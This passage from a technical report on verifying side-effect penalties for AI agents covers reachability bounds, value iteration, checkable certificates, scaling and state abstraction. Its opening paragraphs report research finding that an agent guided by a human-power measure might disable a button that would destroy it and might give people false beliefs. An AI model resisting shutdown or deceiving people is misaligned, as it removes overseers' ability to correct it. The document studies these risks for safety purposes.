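Measuring human power does not automatically protect the off-switch either. Heitzig and Potham find that an agent guided by their measure would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently end the help it adds to people's power. They also expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people attain their goals. In both cases, gains on some goals make up for a loss elsewhere. Heitzig and Potham mention that the measure could serve as a constraint, such as a rule that long-term human power must not fall below its initial level, but a limit on a total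 still allows such trades.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses several concepts of human control, including a stricter condition called non-obstruction. It requires that switching the system on leaves a person no worse off, whichever goal from a chosen set they have. If the set includes being able to destroy the system, an agent that disables the button fails, however helpful it is otherwise. But every system fails if the set includes the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI system.

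## How can a verifier compute guaranteed bounds on these measures?

In a large model, programs usually approximate optimal values. Approximation is riskier for side-effect measures than for ordinary planning, because each measure subtracts one optimal value from another. If the estimate at the baseline state is too low, an option the agent destroyed seems hardly to have existed. The AUP planning agents of Turner and colleagues used auxiliary values that another agent had learned by trial and error, so nothing limited the error in the penalty. A verifier needs a range that is certain to contain each value.

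### An upper bound at one state, a lower bound at the other

Let L(s; x) and U(s; x) be proven lower and upper bounds on the reachability of *x* from *s*. The loss is largest if the baseline state *s′* is as good as its upper bound allows and the current state *s* is as bad as its lower bound allows. Relative reachability therefore lies between

(1/|S|) × Σ over states x of max( L(s′; x) − U(s; x), 0 )

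and

(1/|S|) × Σ over states x of max( U(s′; x) − L(s; x), 0 )

The verifier needs only the second expression to prove that a loss is small. But a method that produces only lower bounds can't supply it, however accurate those bounds are.

If the verifier knows every reachability to within 0.01, it knows each difference, and so the average, to within 0.02. For the broken vase, the true penalty is 0.542 and the range is 0.530 to 0.554. The margin is 0.012 rather than 0.02 because states a and b become easier to reach by far more than the possible error, so they still count as zero. For the first step of the detour, the true penalty is 0.038 and the range is 0.030 to 0.050. The errors can therefore change this small penalty by nearly a third, but the vase penalty by only about 2%.

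A measure that counts gains as well as losses needs both bounds at both states. For a single source of value V,

max( L(s′) − U(s), L(s) − U(s′), 0 ) ≤ | V(s′) − V(s) | ≤ max( U(s′) − L(s), U(s) − L(s′) )

AUP also divides by its scale, so to get an upper bound on the ratio, the verifier has to divide the highest possible penalty by the lowest possible scale. In the vase world, the scale is 18.1, and if the verifier knows each auxiliary value to within 0.01, the ratio for the broken vase is between 0.544 and 0.550. When the scale is close to zero, its lower bound may be zero or negative, which leaves the verifier with no upper bound on the ratio.

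Some cases need less work. An agent that can get back to the baseline state can do from there whatever it could have done before, so

R(s; x) ≥ R(s; s′) × R(s′; x)

for every state *x*. From C the agent can return to A in one step, which gives R(C; A) = 0.9. Stepping onto the detour therefore costs at most a tenth of the average reachability at A, or 0.088. This is more than twice the true penalty, but one lower bound replaces a separate calculation for each goal state. The shortcut doesn't help with the broken vase, because the agent can't get back to A. Nor does a verifier need upper bounds to certify the average optimal value without a baseline, which the game with a goal revealed later supports.

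### Why value iteration can stop too early

The usual way to compute optimal values is value iteration, which repeatedly applies an equation that the true values satisfy. For reachability, Krakovna and colleagues write this equation as

R(x; y) = γ × max over actions a of Σ over states z of p(z | x, a) R(z; y)

with R(y; y) = 1. The program starts with 1 for the goal state and 0 for all others, then uses the equation to update every state, one sweep after another. If the goal is B in the vase world, the first sweep raises C to 0.9, the second raises A to 0.81, and the third changes nothing, so the values are exact. When outcomes depend on chance, the values may keep approaching the true ones without ever getting there, and the program needs a rule for stopping.

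The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the standard rule of stopping once a sweep changes no value by more than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is small, the resulting policy is approximately optimal, which is enough for the book's purpose of finding a good policy. But a verifier needs the values themselves, and these can still be far off when the rule stops. Suppose the agent in the toppled-vase example is so clumsy that each attempt to set the vase upright succeeds with probability 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the upright vase is about 0.50. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0099, so a program with a tolerance of 0.01 stops there. If the agent then breaks the vase, the program computes the loss of this option as 0.01 instead of 0.50.

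With discounting, the size of the last change does limit the error, just not one for one. A sweep multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of values by at most γ. If the last sweep changed no value by more than ε, the next will change none by more than γε, the one after by more than γ²ε, and so on. All the changes still to come add up to at most

γε + γ²ε + γ³ε + … = ε × γ/(1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 249 for the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. In their off-switch example, the error can be about as large as this factor times the tolerance. Staying on forever is worth 250, but value iteration from zero with a tolerance of 0.01 stops at about 247.5. That error of 2.5 is larger than the penalty of 1 that they calculated for disabling the switch in a single-step comparison.

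If the values start at zero and rewards are never negative, the computed value is a lower bound, and adding ε × γ/(1 − γ) gives an upper bound, where ε is the largest change in the last sweep and γ is the discount factor. To get a range 0.01 wide with a discount factor of 0.99, the verifier has to continue until ε is below about 0.0001. It can also run a second calculation from the highest possible value, which is 1 for reachability. The gap between the two calculations shrinks by at least the factor γ in each sweep, so 459 sweeps are enough for the same range. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), the number of sweeps can in the worst case be proportional to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

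### Loops in the undiscounted case

In a deterministic world, a verifier can compute undiscounted reachability exactly by searching for a path. When outcomes are random, the error in value iteration can exceed any fixed multiple of the last change in its estimates. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) give a small MDP in which the best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.75. They ran ordinary value iteration on it in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, with a tolerance of one millionth, and both returned 0.7248.

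Loops cause a different problem. When A is the goal in the vase world, the true reachability from the broken states a and b is 0. Without discounting, the equation for these states requires only that each state's value equal the larger of the two, since the agent can stay put or move to the other state. Any number satisfies this if both states share it, so a calculation that starts from 1 stays at 1. A verifier might then mistake 1 for the true value and conclude that breaking the vase loses nothing.

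An end component is a set of states in which the agent can stay forever. To make the solution unique, the verifier merges each end component into one state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. With A as the goal, it merges a with b and assigns the merged state the value 0, because no action leads out. It also merges C with B, from which the agent can still reach A. This step uses only the graph's structure, not the numerical probabilities.

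Suppose, for a comparison of the available methods, that each attempt to set a toppled vase upright succeeds with probability 0.03, breaks the vase with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves it as it was. An agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. After removing the option of doing nothing, which is a loop, the methods give the following results:

| Method | Sweeps | Result |
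|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, tolerance 0.01 | 28 | 0.51, with no upper bound |
| Interval iteration | 113 | between 0.743 and 0.753 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | exactly 0.75 |
| Optimistic value iteration | at least 106 | between 0.74 and 0.75, or slightly higher |
| Linear programming | none | exactly 0.75 |

Interval iteration runs one calculation from 0 and another from 1 until their results are close enough. It is reliable but can be slow. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, it took roughly 300,000 iterations to find the right answer.

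Their alternative, sound value iteration, computes bounds from the probability *x* of having reached the goal within *k* steps and the probability *y* that the outcome is still undecided. If *p* is the highest success probability of any undecided state, then in that state p ≤ x + yp, so p ≤ x/(1 − y). The same argument with the lowest success probability gives a lower bound. In the vase example, x is 0.03 and y is 0.96 after one step, and the only undecided state is the toppled vase, so both bounds are 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If the agent has to choose between actions, the calculation needs more care, because the best policy for the first *k* steps may not be the best in the long run. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the simple formula would give an upper bound of 0.29 for a true value of 0.5, so their algorithm includes an extra check to prevent this. On their benchmarks, the method was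 about 20% faster than interval iteration on average, but in an example from *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025), one iteration achieves what takes a two-sided method 682 iterations.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) observe in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that ordinary value iteration usually gets close to the true value but does not prove that it has. Their method runs it until it stops, adds a small amount to every value, and then checks this guess with further sweeps. If a sweep raises none of the guessed values, they are upper bounds. In the vase example, the first guess is 0.52. A sweep raises it to 0.53, so the guess fails and ordinary iteration resumes with a smaller tolerance. A guess succeeds only once the lower value has reached 0.74. The method might never finish on some models, but it finished on all 94 benchmark instances tested, usually taking less than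 50% longer than ordinary value iteration.

Linear programming replaces the sweeps with a set of inequalities, which require the value of each state to be at least what every available action would give. The solution is the set of values with the smallest sum that satisfies these inequalities. Loops cause no problem here, because the smallest value that satisfies the inequalities for a and b is 0. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, point out that linear programs take polynomial time, whereas the variants of value iteration can take exponential time in the undiscounted case. But after comparing all these methods in two model checkers, they recommend value iteration, including the optimistic version, as a sensible default. A verifier should also not stop a linear programming solver early. *Randomized Linear Programming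 Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) notes that a small error in the solution can correspond to an arbitrarily large error in the policy.

### Certificates that others can check

A sound method can still give wrong bounds if it is programmed incorrectly. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of 78 benchmark models. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, also warn of rounding errors and faulty third-party software. They have the model checker supply, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

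The certificate for an upper bound is a list with one value per state. The checker sweeps the list once, and if no action at any state gives more than the value listed there, all the listed values are upper bounds. For the goal B with a discount factor of 0.9, the list is 0.81 for A, 0.9 for C, 1 for B, and 0 for a and b. If someone lowered the value for A to 0.7 to hide the loss from breaking the vase, the checker would reject the list, because stepping from A to C gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

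A lower bound has a more intuitive proof: a policy that achieves it. The certificate contains the policy and a list of values, and the checker confirms that following the policy for one step from any state gives at least the listed value. This check is not enough without discounting, because a policy that moves between a and b forever is consistent with a value of 1 for both states, even though it never reaches the goal A. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a ranking function, which assigns each state a number of steps to the goal. Every state with a positive value must have a finite rank, and the policy must have some chance of moving from it to a state with a lower rank. The false certificate fails this check because a and b would each need a lower rank than the other.

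With discounting, a lower bound needs no ranking function. If both broken states had the value 1, a step between them would give only 0.9, so the check would fail. A verifier can use the same tools for discounted reachability by adding a state with no way out and sending the agent there with probability 1 − γ at each step. The probability of reaching *y* in the new model then equals the expected value of γᴺ. The same construction turns the optimal values of AUP into expected total rewards, which Chatterjee and colleagues also certify.

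They built the method into Storm and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually exceeded the time limit for models with more than 10 million. They proved the checker correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for those with up to a million. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, because tiny errors can violate the required inequalities. Rounding lower values down and upper values up made more certificates valid. The team also used the checks to find bugs in its own code.

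These figures are for one goal at a time, and relative reachability needs the calculation for every state, so the computation needed for a full certificate grows much faster than one would expect from the benchmarks. The tools are mature. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write an MDP in Python, check it with Storm and extract the best policy, which a lower bound requires. Storm also handles models that give a range for each transition probability.

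Kohlen and colleagues proved the program correct instead of each result. Their proof covers interval iteration from the mathematical definition down to low-level code with floating-point numbers, and guarantees that the true value lies between the computed bounds. They tested the program on 49 instances with between 1 million and 100 million states. It was as fast as unverified programs and never reached the 10-minute limit. The proof does not guarantee that the bounds end up close together, although they did in every test. It also does not yet cover merging end components or the program that reads in the model.

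Apart from running time, certificates have the advantage for preserving options that they include a way to reach each goal the agent supposedly still can reach. Someone who doubts a verified program's answer has to run the program again, but with a certificate, the owner of the vase could look up the policy for getting from B back to A and see whether it makes sense. In both projects, the Isabelle/HOL proof doesn't cover the step from a model description to the list of states and probabilities, so neither would detect a mistake in that step or a difference between the model and the actual room.

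### From one action to a whole policy

The bounds so far compare two given states. To check a finished policy, the verifier fixes the agent's action in each state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where only chance determines the next state. It then finds every state the policy can lead to and checks the upper bound on the penalty for each action taken there. The detour stays within a limit of 0.1 per action, because neither of its two steps has a penalty above 0.038.

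A limit per action doesn't prevent many small losses from adding up. In a room full of vases, the fourth break adds only 1/16 to undiscounted relative reachability, and later ones add even less. A policy that has already broken three vases could break all the others and stay within a limit of 0.1 at every step. The verifier can instead compute the expected discounted total of the penalties from each state:

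total(s) = penalty(s) + γ × Σ over states z of p(z | s) × total(z)

Here penalty(s) is the expected penalty for the policy's action in *s*. These equations are linear and have no maximum, so they are easier to solve than the reachability equations. But errors in the individual penalties add up. If each penalty may be off by 0.02, the total may be off by up to 0.02/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.99. Doing nothing adds no error under the stepwise baseline, because the verifier then compares a state with itself.

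To compare the agent's state with the baseline of doing nothing since the start, the verifier can use a standard technique to track the agent's state and the baseline state as a pair. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes how model checkers handle properties that depend on history by combining the MDP with a second component that records what has happened. With five states, there are at most 25 pairs, and only five occur in the vase world because the baseline state is always A.

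A trained policy might usually take the detour but still walk straight ahead at A with probability 0.02, and stay at the goal after reaching it. Its loss relative to doing nothing is 0.542 in b and 0.056 in B, so its expected loss at the end is 0.066. The policy meets a limit of 0.1 on the expected loss, but it fails a requirement that the loss exceed 0.1 with a probability of at most 0.01, because that probability is 0.02. The certificate for the 0.02 is again a short list of values: 1 for b, 0.02 for A and 0 for C and B. Checking the value for A only requires calculating 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.

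The limit determines how precise the reachabilities have to be. With errors of up to 0.01, the verifier can only bound the loss in B between 0.048 and 0.068. That whole range is below a limit of 0.1. If the limit is 0.06, the verifier has to count B as a possible violation, and it can only bound the probability of exceeding the limit between 0.02 and 1. It can settle whether the loss in B exceeds 0.06 by computing more precise values for just A and B.

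Developers often retrain an agent after someone has checked it. A verifier can allow for this by fixing only the set of permitted actions and assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices among them, which Hartmanns and Kaminski describe as the standard assumption in verification. In the vase world, the verifier would prohibit the two moves that go through the vase, from A to b and from B to a. An agent that starts at A then stays in A, B or C, and from each of these it can physically reach all five states. The undiscounted loss is therefore 0 for every policy that uses only permitted actions, and the certificate stays valid after retraining if a separate mechanism blocks the two prohibited moves.

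## How does the cost grow with the size of the world model?

Relative reachability has one value for every pair of a current state and a target state. A model with a million states therefore has 10¹² values, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards has 30 million values, or 240 megabytes. Relative reachability needs a separate optimisation for each target state, whereas AUP needs one for each auxiliary reward.

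Suppose each of the million states has five actions, and each action has two possible outcomes. One sweep of value iteration then takes 10 million elementary steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 459 sweeps reduce the error to 1% of the largest possible value. A processor that performs a billion steps per second takes about 5 seconds for one goal, a little over two minutes for 30 auxiliary rewards, and 53 days for a million target states.

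Running time is a bigger obstacle than storage, because the verifier doesn't have to keep the whole table. To compare two states, it can solve for one target, add the loss to a running total and discard the other values. But a certificate that lets others check the result needs the values for every target, which again takes terabytes.

The future-task reward looks much worse at first, because each value depends on the states of both the agent and the reference agent. With a million states, that is 10¹² pairs for each goal and 10¹⁸ in total. But the formula can be rearranged. If N and N′ are the two agents' arrival times, which the measure treats as independent, then

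E[ γ^max(N, N′) ] = (1 − γ) × Σ over k ≥ 0 of γᵏ P(N ≤ k) P(N′ ≤ k)

For each goal, the verifier finds the best policy, then computes the probability of reaching the goal within *k* steps from each state, using one sweep for each *k*. It then adds up the products for the pairs it needs. This roughly doubles the work for relative reachability. The formula still gives 0.765 for the two toppled vases.

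### One search for all targets

If no outcomes are random, a much faster method is to search outward from one state along the available moves. This finds the smallest number of moves to every state that can be reached. From A in the vase world, the search finds C and b after one move, and B and a after two. From b, it finds only a. These two searches give all the reachabilities needed for the penalty of 0.542. In the model with a million states, two searches take about 10 million computing steps, or a hundredth of a second.

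Krakovna and colleagues use a related shortcut in their 2018 program. Whenever the agent makes a move, the program checks whether that move shortens the route from any state that can reach its start to any state reachable from its end. This also assumes a deterministic world, and the program still stores a value for every pair of states. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent in the running time for shortest paths between all pairs of *n* states from 3 to 2.9995. For a million states, the smaller exponent alone cuts the running time by less than 1%, and a separate search from every state is much faster when each state has only a few actions.

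One search can serve every target if the agent can plan its whole route in advance, which requires each move to have only one possible outcome. When a move has several possible outcomes, the agent needs to know what to do after each of them, and that depends on the target. The calculation therefore has to work backwards from the target, which gives the reachability of one target from every state instead of every target from one state.

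Forward searches can still give sound bounds on reachability. The upper bound is γᵈ, where *d* is the fewest steps in which the agent could arrive if every random outcome were favorable. For a lower bound, the agent can pick one route and give up if a random outcome takes it off that route. Its reachability is at least the product of γ × p over the steps of the route, where p is the probability of the outcome each step requires. For the toppled vase that the agent sets upright with probability one half, the bounds are 0.45 and 0.9, and the true value is 0.82. For a robot that slips on 1% of its steps, the lower bound is 90% of the upper bound on a ten-step route but 37% on a hundred-step route. The method therefore works well for short routes in nearly deterministic worlds.

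### Sampling the target states

Relative reachability is an average of losses between 0 and 1, so a verifier can estimate it from a random sample of target states. If it draws *m* targets independently, with equal probability for each state, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( error of at least ε ) ≤ 2 e^(−2mε²)

To keep the error below 0.05 with 99% confidence, the sample size *m* has to be about 1,060. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for a thousand states or a trillion. In the example with a million states, the calculation takes about 80 minutes instead of 53 days.

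Making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many targets. An error of 0.05 is small enough to detect a loss like the 0.542 for the broken vase, but it is larger than the entire 0.038 penalty for a step of the detour. Checking more actions adds far fewer targets. To have 99% confidence in a thousand comparisons at once, the verifier needs about 2,440 targets, compared with 1,060 for a single comparison.

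The result is statistical and not a proof, because up to one sample in a hundred gives an estimate that is off by 0.05 or more, and the verifier can't tell whether it has drawn one. The confidence level also assumes that the verifier draws the targets after the developers have fixed the policy. Otherwise the developers could train the agent to keep exactly those targets reachable. If an action makes 100 of the million states unreachable, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. Even computing the exact average would hardly help, since the loss is only 0.0001.

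Sampling reduces the number of optimisations, but each one still covers the whole model, so sampling doesn't help when the model has too many states to list.

### Models built from many parts

Twenty vases, each either intact or broken, have 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million states before counting the agent's position. Each additional vase doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs of states.

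Faster hardware only postpones the problem. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *N* professors who each have to answer a poll. Each professor is away, answering or done, so there are 3ᴺ states. The paper's program, Tessa, turns the calculation into operations on large arrays of numbers, which suit graphics processors. On three benchmarks, Tessa was more than 100 times as fast as the next best tool on the hardest instances that any other tool could solve. But its running time still grows exponentially, and a 100-fold speedup allows only about four more professors. Tessa also handles only Markov chains, so a verifier could use it to compute the risk to the vase under a fixed policy, but not reachability, which requires a maximum over policies.

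Model checkers can also handle very large models with choices (MDPs). In *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) kept most of the model on disk and loaded one part at a time. They analysed an MDP with 3.5 billion states in less than 8 hours, using at most 2 gigabytes of memory. Even so, 32 vases, each either intact or broken, have more combinations than that. If every goal took 8 hours on one machine, 30 auxiliary rewards would take 10 days, 1,060 sampled targets almost a year, and all 3.5 billion targets about 3 million years.

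The goals are independent, so a verifier can divide them among many machines. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format that makes this easier. One tool lists the states and saves the model, and several copies of a model checker then load it and check different properties in parallel.

Dividing the work for a single goal is less efficient. In *Inside madupite*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025) describe a solver that distributes a discounted MDP over a computing cluster and can handle millions of states. They estimate that 95% of the program can run in parallel, which limits the speedup to about 20 times with any number of processors. This approach is mainly useful when the model doesn't fit into one machine's memory. Giving late losses much weight requires a discount factor close to 1. With suitable settings, the solver's running time hardly increased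 as the discount factor rose, while methods based on value iteration became very slow.

There is less evidence about scaling with the number of goals. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a program running on a graphics processor outperformed Storm and PRISM on most models, but notes that researchers have not sufficiently evaluated scaling with the number of objectives. It also addresses a different problem, finding one policy that meets several objectives together, whereas option measures allow a different policy for each goal.

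For some models, a verifier doesn't need to list every state. If 20 vases don't affect one another, it can analyse each separately and multiply the results. Each broken vase halves the share of combinations still reachable, so after three breaks the undiscounted loss is 7/8. This doesn't work if, for example, one falling vase can knock over another. Modellers can also merge similar states to save work, but this changes what counts as lost.

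### Exact and learned values in the future-task experiments

Another option is to train a neural network to estimate the values. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared this with exact calculation in five small grids. Sushi and Box again test whether the agent takes the dish and where it pushes the box. In Vase, a vase now stands on the shortest path to the goal. The two Soko-coin grids contain two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it can do so faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them.

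The agents learned by Q-learning. Both versions of the future-task reward used a sample of 10 future tasks, so "exact" refers only to the value of each task. For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and chose the highest one that still allowed the agent to do its current task. The table shows the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and of side effects for the other grids, over the last 1,000 episodes:

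| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

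With exact values and a reference agent, there were no failures in the four grids where the calculation was possible. A reward for being able to return to the starting state didn't help in Soko-coin, because collecting a coin already makes that impossible.

The exact method ran out of memory when the grid had three boxes and three coins instead of two of each. In a hypothetical grid with 20 open squares, two boxes and two coins give 13,680 possible states, and a table of all pairs of states takes up 1.5 gigabytes. With three of each, there are 155,040 states and the table takes up 192 gigabytes.

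On the largest grid, the neural version reduced the average number of side effects from 3 to 1.04, but the agent still ruined about one box in three. The comparison with the exact version on the smaller Soko-coin grid is not entirely fair to the network, because its agents trained for 100,000 episodes instead of a million, used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and only had to earn 90% of the task reward when Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from errors in the network's estimates.

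### What a learned value proves

The network turns the current state and the goal state into five numbers each and combines them into an estimate between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates more closely satisfy the reachability equation on moves the agent has made. But estimates can nearly satisfy the equation and still be badly wrong. Suppose the goal is A, and the network gives both broken states, a and b, a reachability of 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation requires each value to equal 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The mismatch is only 0.03, but the true value is 0, so the error is 0.3, ten times the mismatch. A verifier using these estimates would compute the loss of A as 0.7 instead of 1.

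A careful agent makes this worse because it rarely breaks a vase once it has finished exploring. The network therefore gets little training data from states with broken vases, and the verifier needs the values of those states to measure the loss.

To turn the estimates into bounds, the verifier has to check the equation at every state. As with value iteration, the largest mismatch *r* then limits the error, here to r/(1 − γ). Adding this amount to every estimate gives an upper bound that passes the certificate check of Chatterjee and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1, which is the whole range of possible values.

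This check takes one sweep instead of 459, so a good network would save a lot of work. But the sweep has to cover every state for each goal. Checking a random sample of states isn't enough, because a wrong value at one unchecked state can make the values at many others wrong without causing a mismatch at those states. For models with too many states to list, someone would have to prove a limit on the mismatch for whole regions of states.

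A learned policy is more useful here than a learned value, because the agent can achieve at least what the policy achieves. The verifier can draw 1,060 random target states, run the policy once towards each from the agent's current state, and count how often it arrives. If it reaches 98% of the targets, the average undiscounted reachability is at least 0.93 with 99% confidence. The undiscounted loss relative to any baseline is then at most 0.07, since no reachability can exceed 1. This requires a simulator and a way to draw states at random, but not a list of transitions. The bound is useful only if the agent can still reach almost every state. In a room where the vase was broken from the start, the policy reaches at most two of the five states, so the verifier can't certify a loss limit below 0.6 even for an agent that does nothing.

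## How does the description of states change what counts as lost?

Relative reachability averages over states, so the score depends on how many states the modellers use to describe each situation. The vase world has five states because its model records the agent's location and whether the vase is intact. Someone who cares only about the vase could describe the same room with two states, intact and broken. Breaking the vase then makes one of the two states unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Someone who cares only about the agent's location could use three states, for the start, the detour and the goal. In that model the agent can walk from any location to any other, so breaking the vase has no undiscounted penalty. With discounting, the penalty is 0.033, the same as for a harmless step onto the detour.

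### The same act with different scores

Extra detail can distort the score as much as missing detail. Suppose the model also records which of 100 arrangements the shards lie in, and the agent can freely change one arrangement into another. There are now 200 states with a broken vase and still only three with an intact one. If the model instead records ten ways of arranging flowers in the intact vase, there are 30 intact states and two broken ones. The undiscounted penalties for breaking the vase are:

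| What the model records | States | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 3 | 0 |
| Location, vase and shards | 203 | 0.015 |
| Vase only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Location and vase | 5 | 0.6 |
| Location, vase and flowers | 32 | 0.94 |

A verifier with a limit of 0.1 would pass the vase-breaking agent under the first two descriptions and reject it under the others. Krakovna and colleagues criticise some other side-effect methods for relying on hand-picked features of the state. Relative reachability also relies on such features, because someone has to decide which ones distinguish states.

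A lamp that the agent can switch on and off doubles the number of intact states and the number of broken ones, so the undiscounted penalty stays at 0.6. Discounting makes the penalty depend on this harmless detail. If there are twenty lamps and switching each one takes a step, the average target state is ten steps further away, so losing it counts for less. Each lamp multiplies the penalty by (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Twenty lamps reduce the discounted penalty for the broken vase from 0.542 to 0.194, and a hundred reduce it to 0.003. The penalty for stepping onto the detour shrinks by the same factor, so designers could compensate with a larger penalty weight, but a verifier would have to change its limit whenever a lamp was added.

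Whether the penalty halves with each further broken vase also depends on the description. It does when the model records which vases are broken. If the model records only how many are broken, twenty vases give 21 states, and each break makes one of them unreachable. The first vase and the tenth then each add 1/21, or about 0.048, to the penalty. But the model no longer distinguishes an heirloom from a cheap vase, and a limit of 0.1 per action would let the agent break all twenty, one at a time.

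### Dust and clocks

Including irreversible details in the description of states inflates the penalty. For example, a model might leave out the agent's location but include ten specks of dust on the detour, each either in its original place or somewhere else. The direct route has no dust because people walk along it. Taking the detour disturbs all ten specks, and the agent can't put them back exactly. Only one in 2¹⁰ of the previously reachable states remains reachable, so the penalty is 0.999. Breaking the vase still has a penalty of 0.5, so an agent trained with this penalty would take the direct route and break the vase to avoid disturbing the dust.

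A clock is a more reasonable variable to include, since many tasks have deadlines. Turner and colleagues use the moving hands of a clock as an example of normal change that a starting-state baseline penalises. If the vase world includes a clock that advances at every step from 0 to 9, and the episode ends at 9, there are 50 states. An agent that does nothing for five steps then gets an undiscounted penalty of 0.5 with the starting-state baseline, because it can no longer reach the states with earlier times.

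The stepwise inaction baseline removes this penalty, since the clock advances in the baseline too, but the clock still has other effects. Stepping onto the detour at time 0 has a penalty of 0.04, even without discounting, because the agent can no longer be at the start at time 1 or at b at time 2. Breaking the vase at time 0 has a penalty of 0.48. At the last step, both actions have a penalty of 0.02, because each rules out only the start at time 9 and the model has no later time at which the loss of the vase could count.

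The similarity-based version of reachability solves the dust problem if someone declares that states differing only in dust are perfect substitutes. It doesn't solve the shard problem, because even if every arrangement of shards is as good as any other, 200 of the 203 targets still have a broken vase. Weighting the states solves the shard problem, provided that a modeller who splits a state divides its weight among the parts. If the intact states together have a weight of 0.6, breaking the vase has an undiscounted penalty of 0.6 however many arrangements of flowers or shards there are. Equal weights therefore give the most weight to whatever the modellers described in the most detail, so they are not a neutral default.

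### When a merged model gives the wrong reachability

Modellers also merge states to save computation, and this can make the calculated reachabilities wrong even if everyone agrees on which targets count. Suppose the target is C and the verifier merges A with a, and B with b, so that its model records only the location. Going round the vase leads from A to C but has no effect in a. If the model averages these two cases, the action succeeds from the merged start with probability one half, and the reachability of C from there is 0.82, as in the toppled-vase example. The true value is 0.9 from A and 0 from a. The merged goal also gets 0.82, so the calculation would show that walking through the vase doesn't make C any harder to reach.

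Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* that averaging guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the agent can do. Always underestimating what it can do wouldn't be safe either, because bounding the loss requires an upper bound at the baseline state and a lower bound at the current one. A single merged model with ordinary transition probabilities can't provide both unless the merge is exact.

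### Exact merging

A merge is exact if the merged states behave alike for the goal in question. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives the usual condition, which is that merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. Two states that meet this condition for every action are bisimilar. For the target C, the vase world has three groups: C, A with B, and a with b. From A and B, one action leads to C and another leads to a broken vase. From a and b, every action leads to a or b. The three-state model therefore gives the exact reachabilities of C, 0.9 from A and B and 0 from a and b.

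The goal determines which states can merge. If the target is a, the verifier has to keep a and b separate, because they are at different distances from a. A single model that is exact for every target of relative reachability must keep all five states separate, since each state is a target, but the verifier can instead use a different merged model for each target. AUP has fewer goals, so more states can merge. If the auxiliary reward is the number of intact vases, and all twenty vases are equally easy to break, the verifier can merge about a million combinations into 21 groups without error.

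Bisimulation is stricter than necessary, because A and C have the same optimal value for the reward "vase intact" but aren't bisimilar, since the agent can break the vase in one step from A and not from C. It is also fragile. If a robot slips with probability 0.010 on one patch of floor and 0.012 on another, the two patches can't merge exactly. A verifier can merge them anyway and bound the error. Let ε be the largest difference between the probability that a true state and its merged version assign to any set of groups, and let *e* be the largest error in a reachability. One step adds at most ε to the error, and discounting shrinks the sum, so

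e ≤ γ(e + ε), which gives e ≤ ε × γ/(1 − γ)

With an averaged slip probability of 0.011, ε is 0.001, and with a discount factor of 0.99 each reachability is within 0.099 of its true value. The loss is the difference between two reachabilities, so it is known only to within about 0.2. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* gives a similar bound on the gap between the optimal values of the two models. But a bound based on the largest mismatch anywhere is usually too loose to show that a loss is small.

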